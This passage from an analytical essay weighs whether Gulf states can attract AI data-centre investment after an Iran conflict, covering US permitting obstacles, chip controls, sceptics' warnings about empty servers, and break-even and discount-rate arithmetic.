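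Opposition has already affected large projects. *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the American developer QTS cancelled its Digital Gateway project in Virginia. Deutsche Bank's analyst ranked Virginia as the world's most attractive place for data centres. American developers also depend on foreign equipment. Imports met 71% of US demand for large transformers in 2023, and AGSI expects new White House restrictions on foreign grid components to cause further delays.

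The Gulf would need only a small share of American demand. OpenAI has announced plans for 10 GW of Nvidia systems and 10 GW of its own chips made with Broadcom. If a fifth of that went to the UAE, it would fill the 4 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus that has no construction dates. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* argues more generally that Gulf states are "increasingly indispensable" to the growth of AI.

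A company that one county turns away can try another county or state before it looks abroad, so "indispensable" seems too strong. The Carnegie Endowment found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and that American projects moved faster than in most other countries. In June the Carnegie Endowment (2026) also proposed that democracies speed up permits and grid connections so that together they could compete with authoritarian states for AI infrastructure. Demand that leaves the United States could therefore go to democracies outside Iran's range.

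This demand differs from the kind Alexander and Soliman emphasise, which depends on the Gulf's short distance to users in India and East Africa. An American company that cannot build at home mainly wants power and a quick permit, and could use an Abu Dhabi site to train models or do other work that does not need fast responses. It would also be less exposed to cut cables, but would have no particular reason to prefer the Gulf to any other place with spare electricity.

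American politics can help or hurt the Gulf. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) suggests that uncertain American policy and turmoil at Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang stepped down in November, could give Gulf technology companies an edge. But Hancock reports that the same turmoil gave members of Congress new arguments for adding chip controls to the annual defence bill, and Gulf data centres cannot replace American ones if Washington limits their chips. In October, before Huang left, Nvidia said its plans for the region "have not changed" (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that he expected the company to honour its contracts but announce fewer new deals.

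### The case against

Aalok Mehta said the war shattered the "illusion of long-term stability", which implies that the region was never as safe as investors believed. If he is right, even a credible peace would not return investors to their low risk estimates of 2025. The Next Web also cites Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, who said future data centres would need physical protection and companies might build them underground or in another country.

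In an article for CSIS, Joseph Farsakh asks how a company's board could justify a ten-year commitment in a place under active missile and drone threat. He nevertheless expects Gulf governments to keep investing in technology.

Winston Ma thinks the data centres may get built and still fail. In April he argued that Gulf governments would not abandon infrastructure they saw as essential to the nation. His September warning about "empty servers" is compatible with that argument, because a government that finishes a data centre still cannot force foreign companies to rent it.

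At the midpoint of Soliman's estimate, a gigawatt of chips and buildings costs about $8 billion a year over five years. If a full site earned $8.8 billion a year in rent, the owner would need tenants for about 91% of the space to break even, ignoring electricity. With half the site empty, the owner would lose about $3.6 billion a year.

A commercial developer might not survive that loss, but it is less than 0.1% of the $5 trillion that Gulf funds manage. Abu Dhabi could keep funding a gigawatt of half-empty data centres for years, so its ability to keep building is weak evidence that the plan is succeeding. Signed leases from foreign customers would be much stronger.

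### Disagreements about facts and about time

The two sides agree on more than they appear to. None of the sceptics cited here denies that the Gulf has money, land and energy, and both Alexander and Soliman accept that the attacks damaged its reputation. Even Marks, who warned in the first week of the war that Gulf planners could not assume stability, wrote that the conflict did not invalidate their ambitions.

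The optimists and sceptics do disagree about some facts, and later events have mostly supported the sceptics on two of them. Soliman wrote that Iran had failed to create hesitation, but Pure DC paused new investment and other deals slowed. Ma wrote in April that "the system absorbed the strike", and DC Byte said major workloads had moved successfully, but in September AWS announced that some customers had permanently lost data. The optimists have been more accurate about the state investors, who kept spending.

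Other arguments are mainly about time. KKR's Tara Davies talks about decades, while a private developer may need tenants within two or three years. If the war delays a $1 billion payment by three years, the payment's present value falls by about $110 million for a state fund that wants a return of 4% a year, and by about $290 million for a private investor that wants 12%. The two can therefore make different decisions even if they agree on when the war will end.

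The argument about time also depends on how fast demand for computing will grow, which nobody yet knows. Soliman believes demand near the Gulf is growing faster than anyone can build data centres. If he is right, a campus that opens three years late should still find customers. If demand levels out, as some analysts expect, companies may already have signed long leases in India, Europe or the United States by the time the Gulf is safe enough for them.
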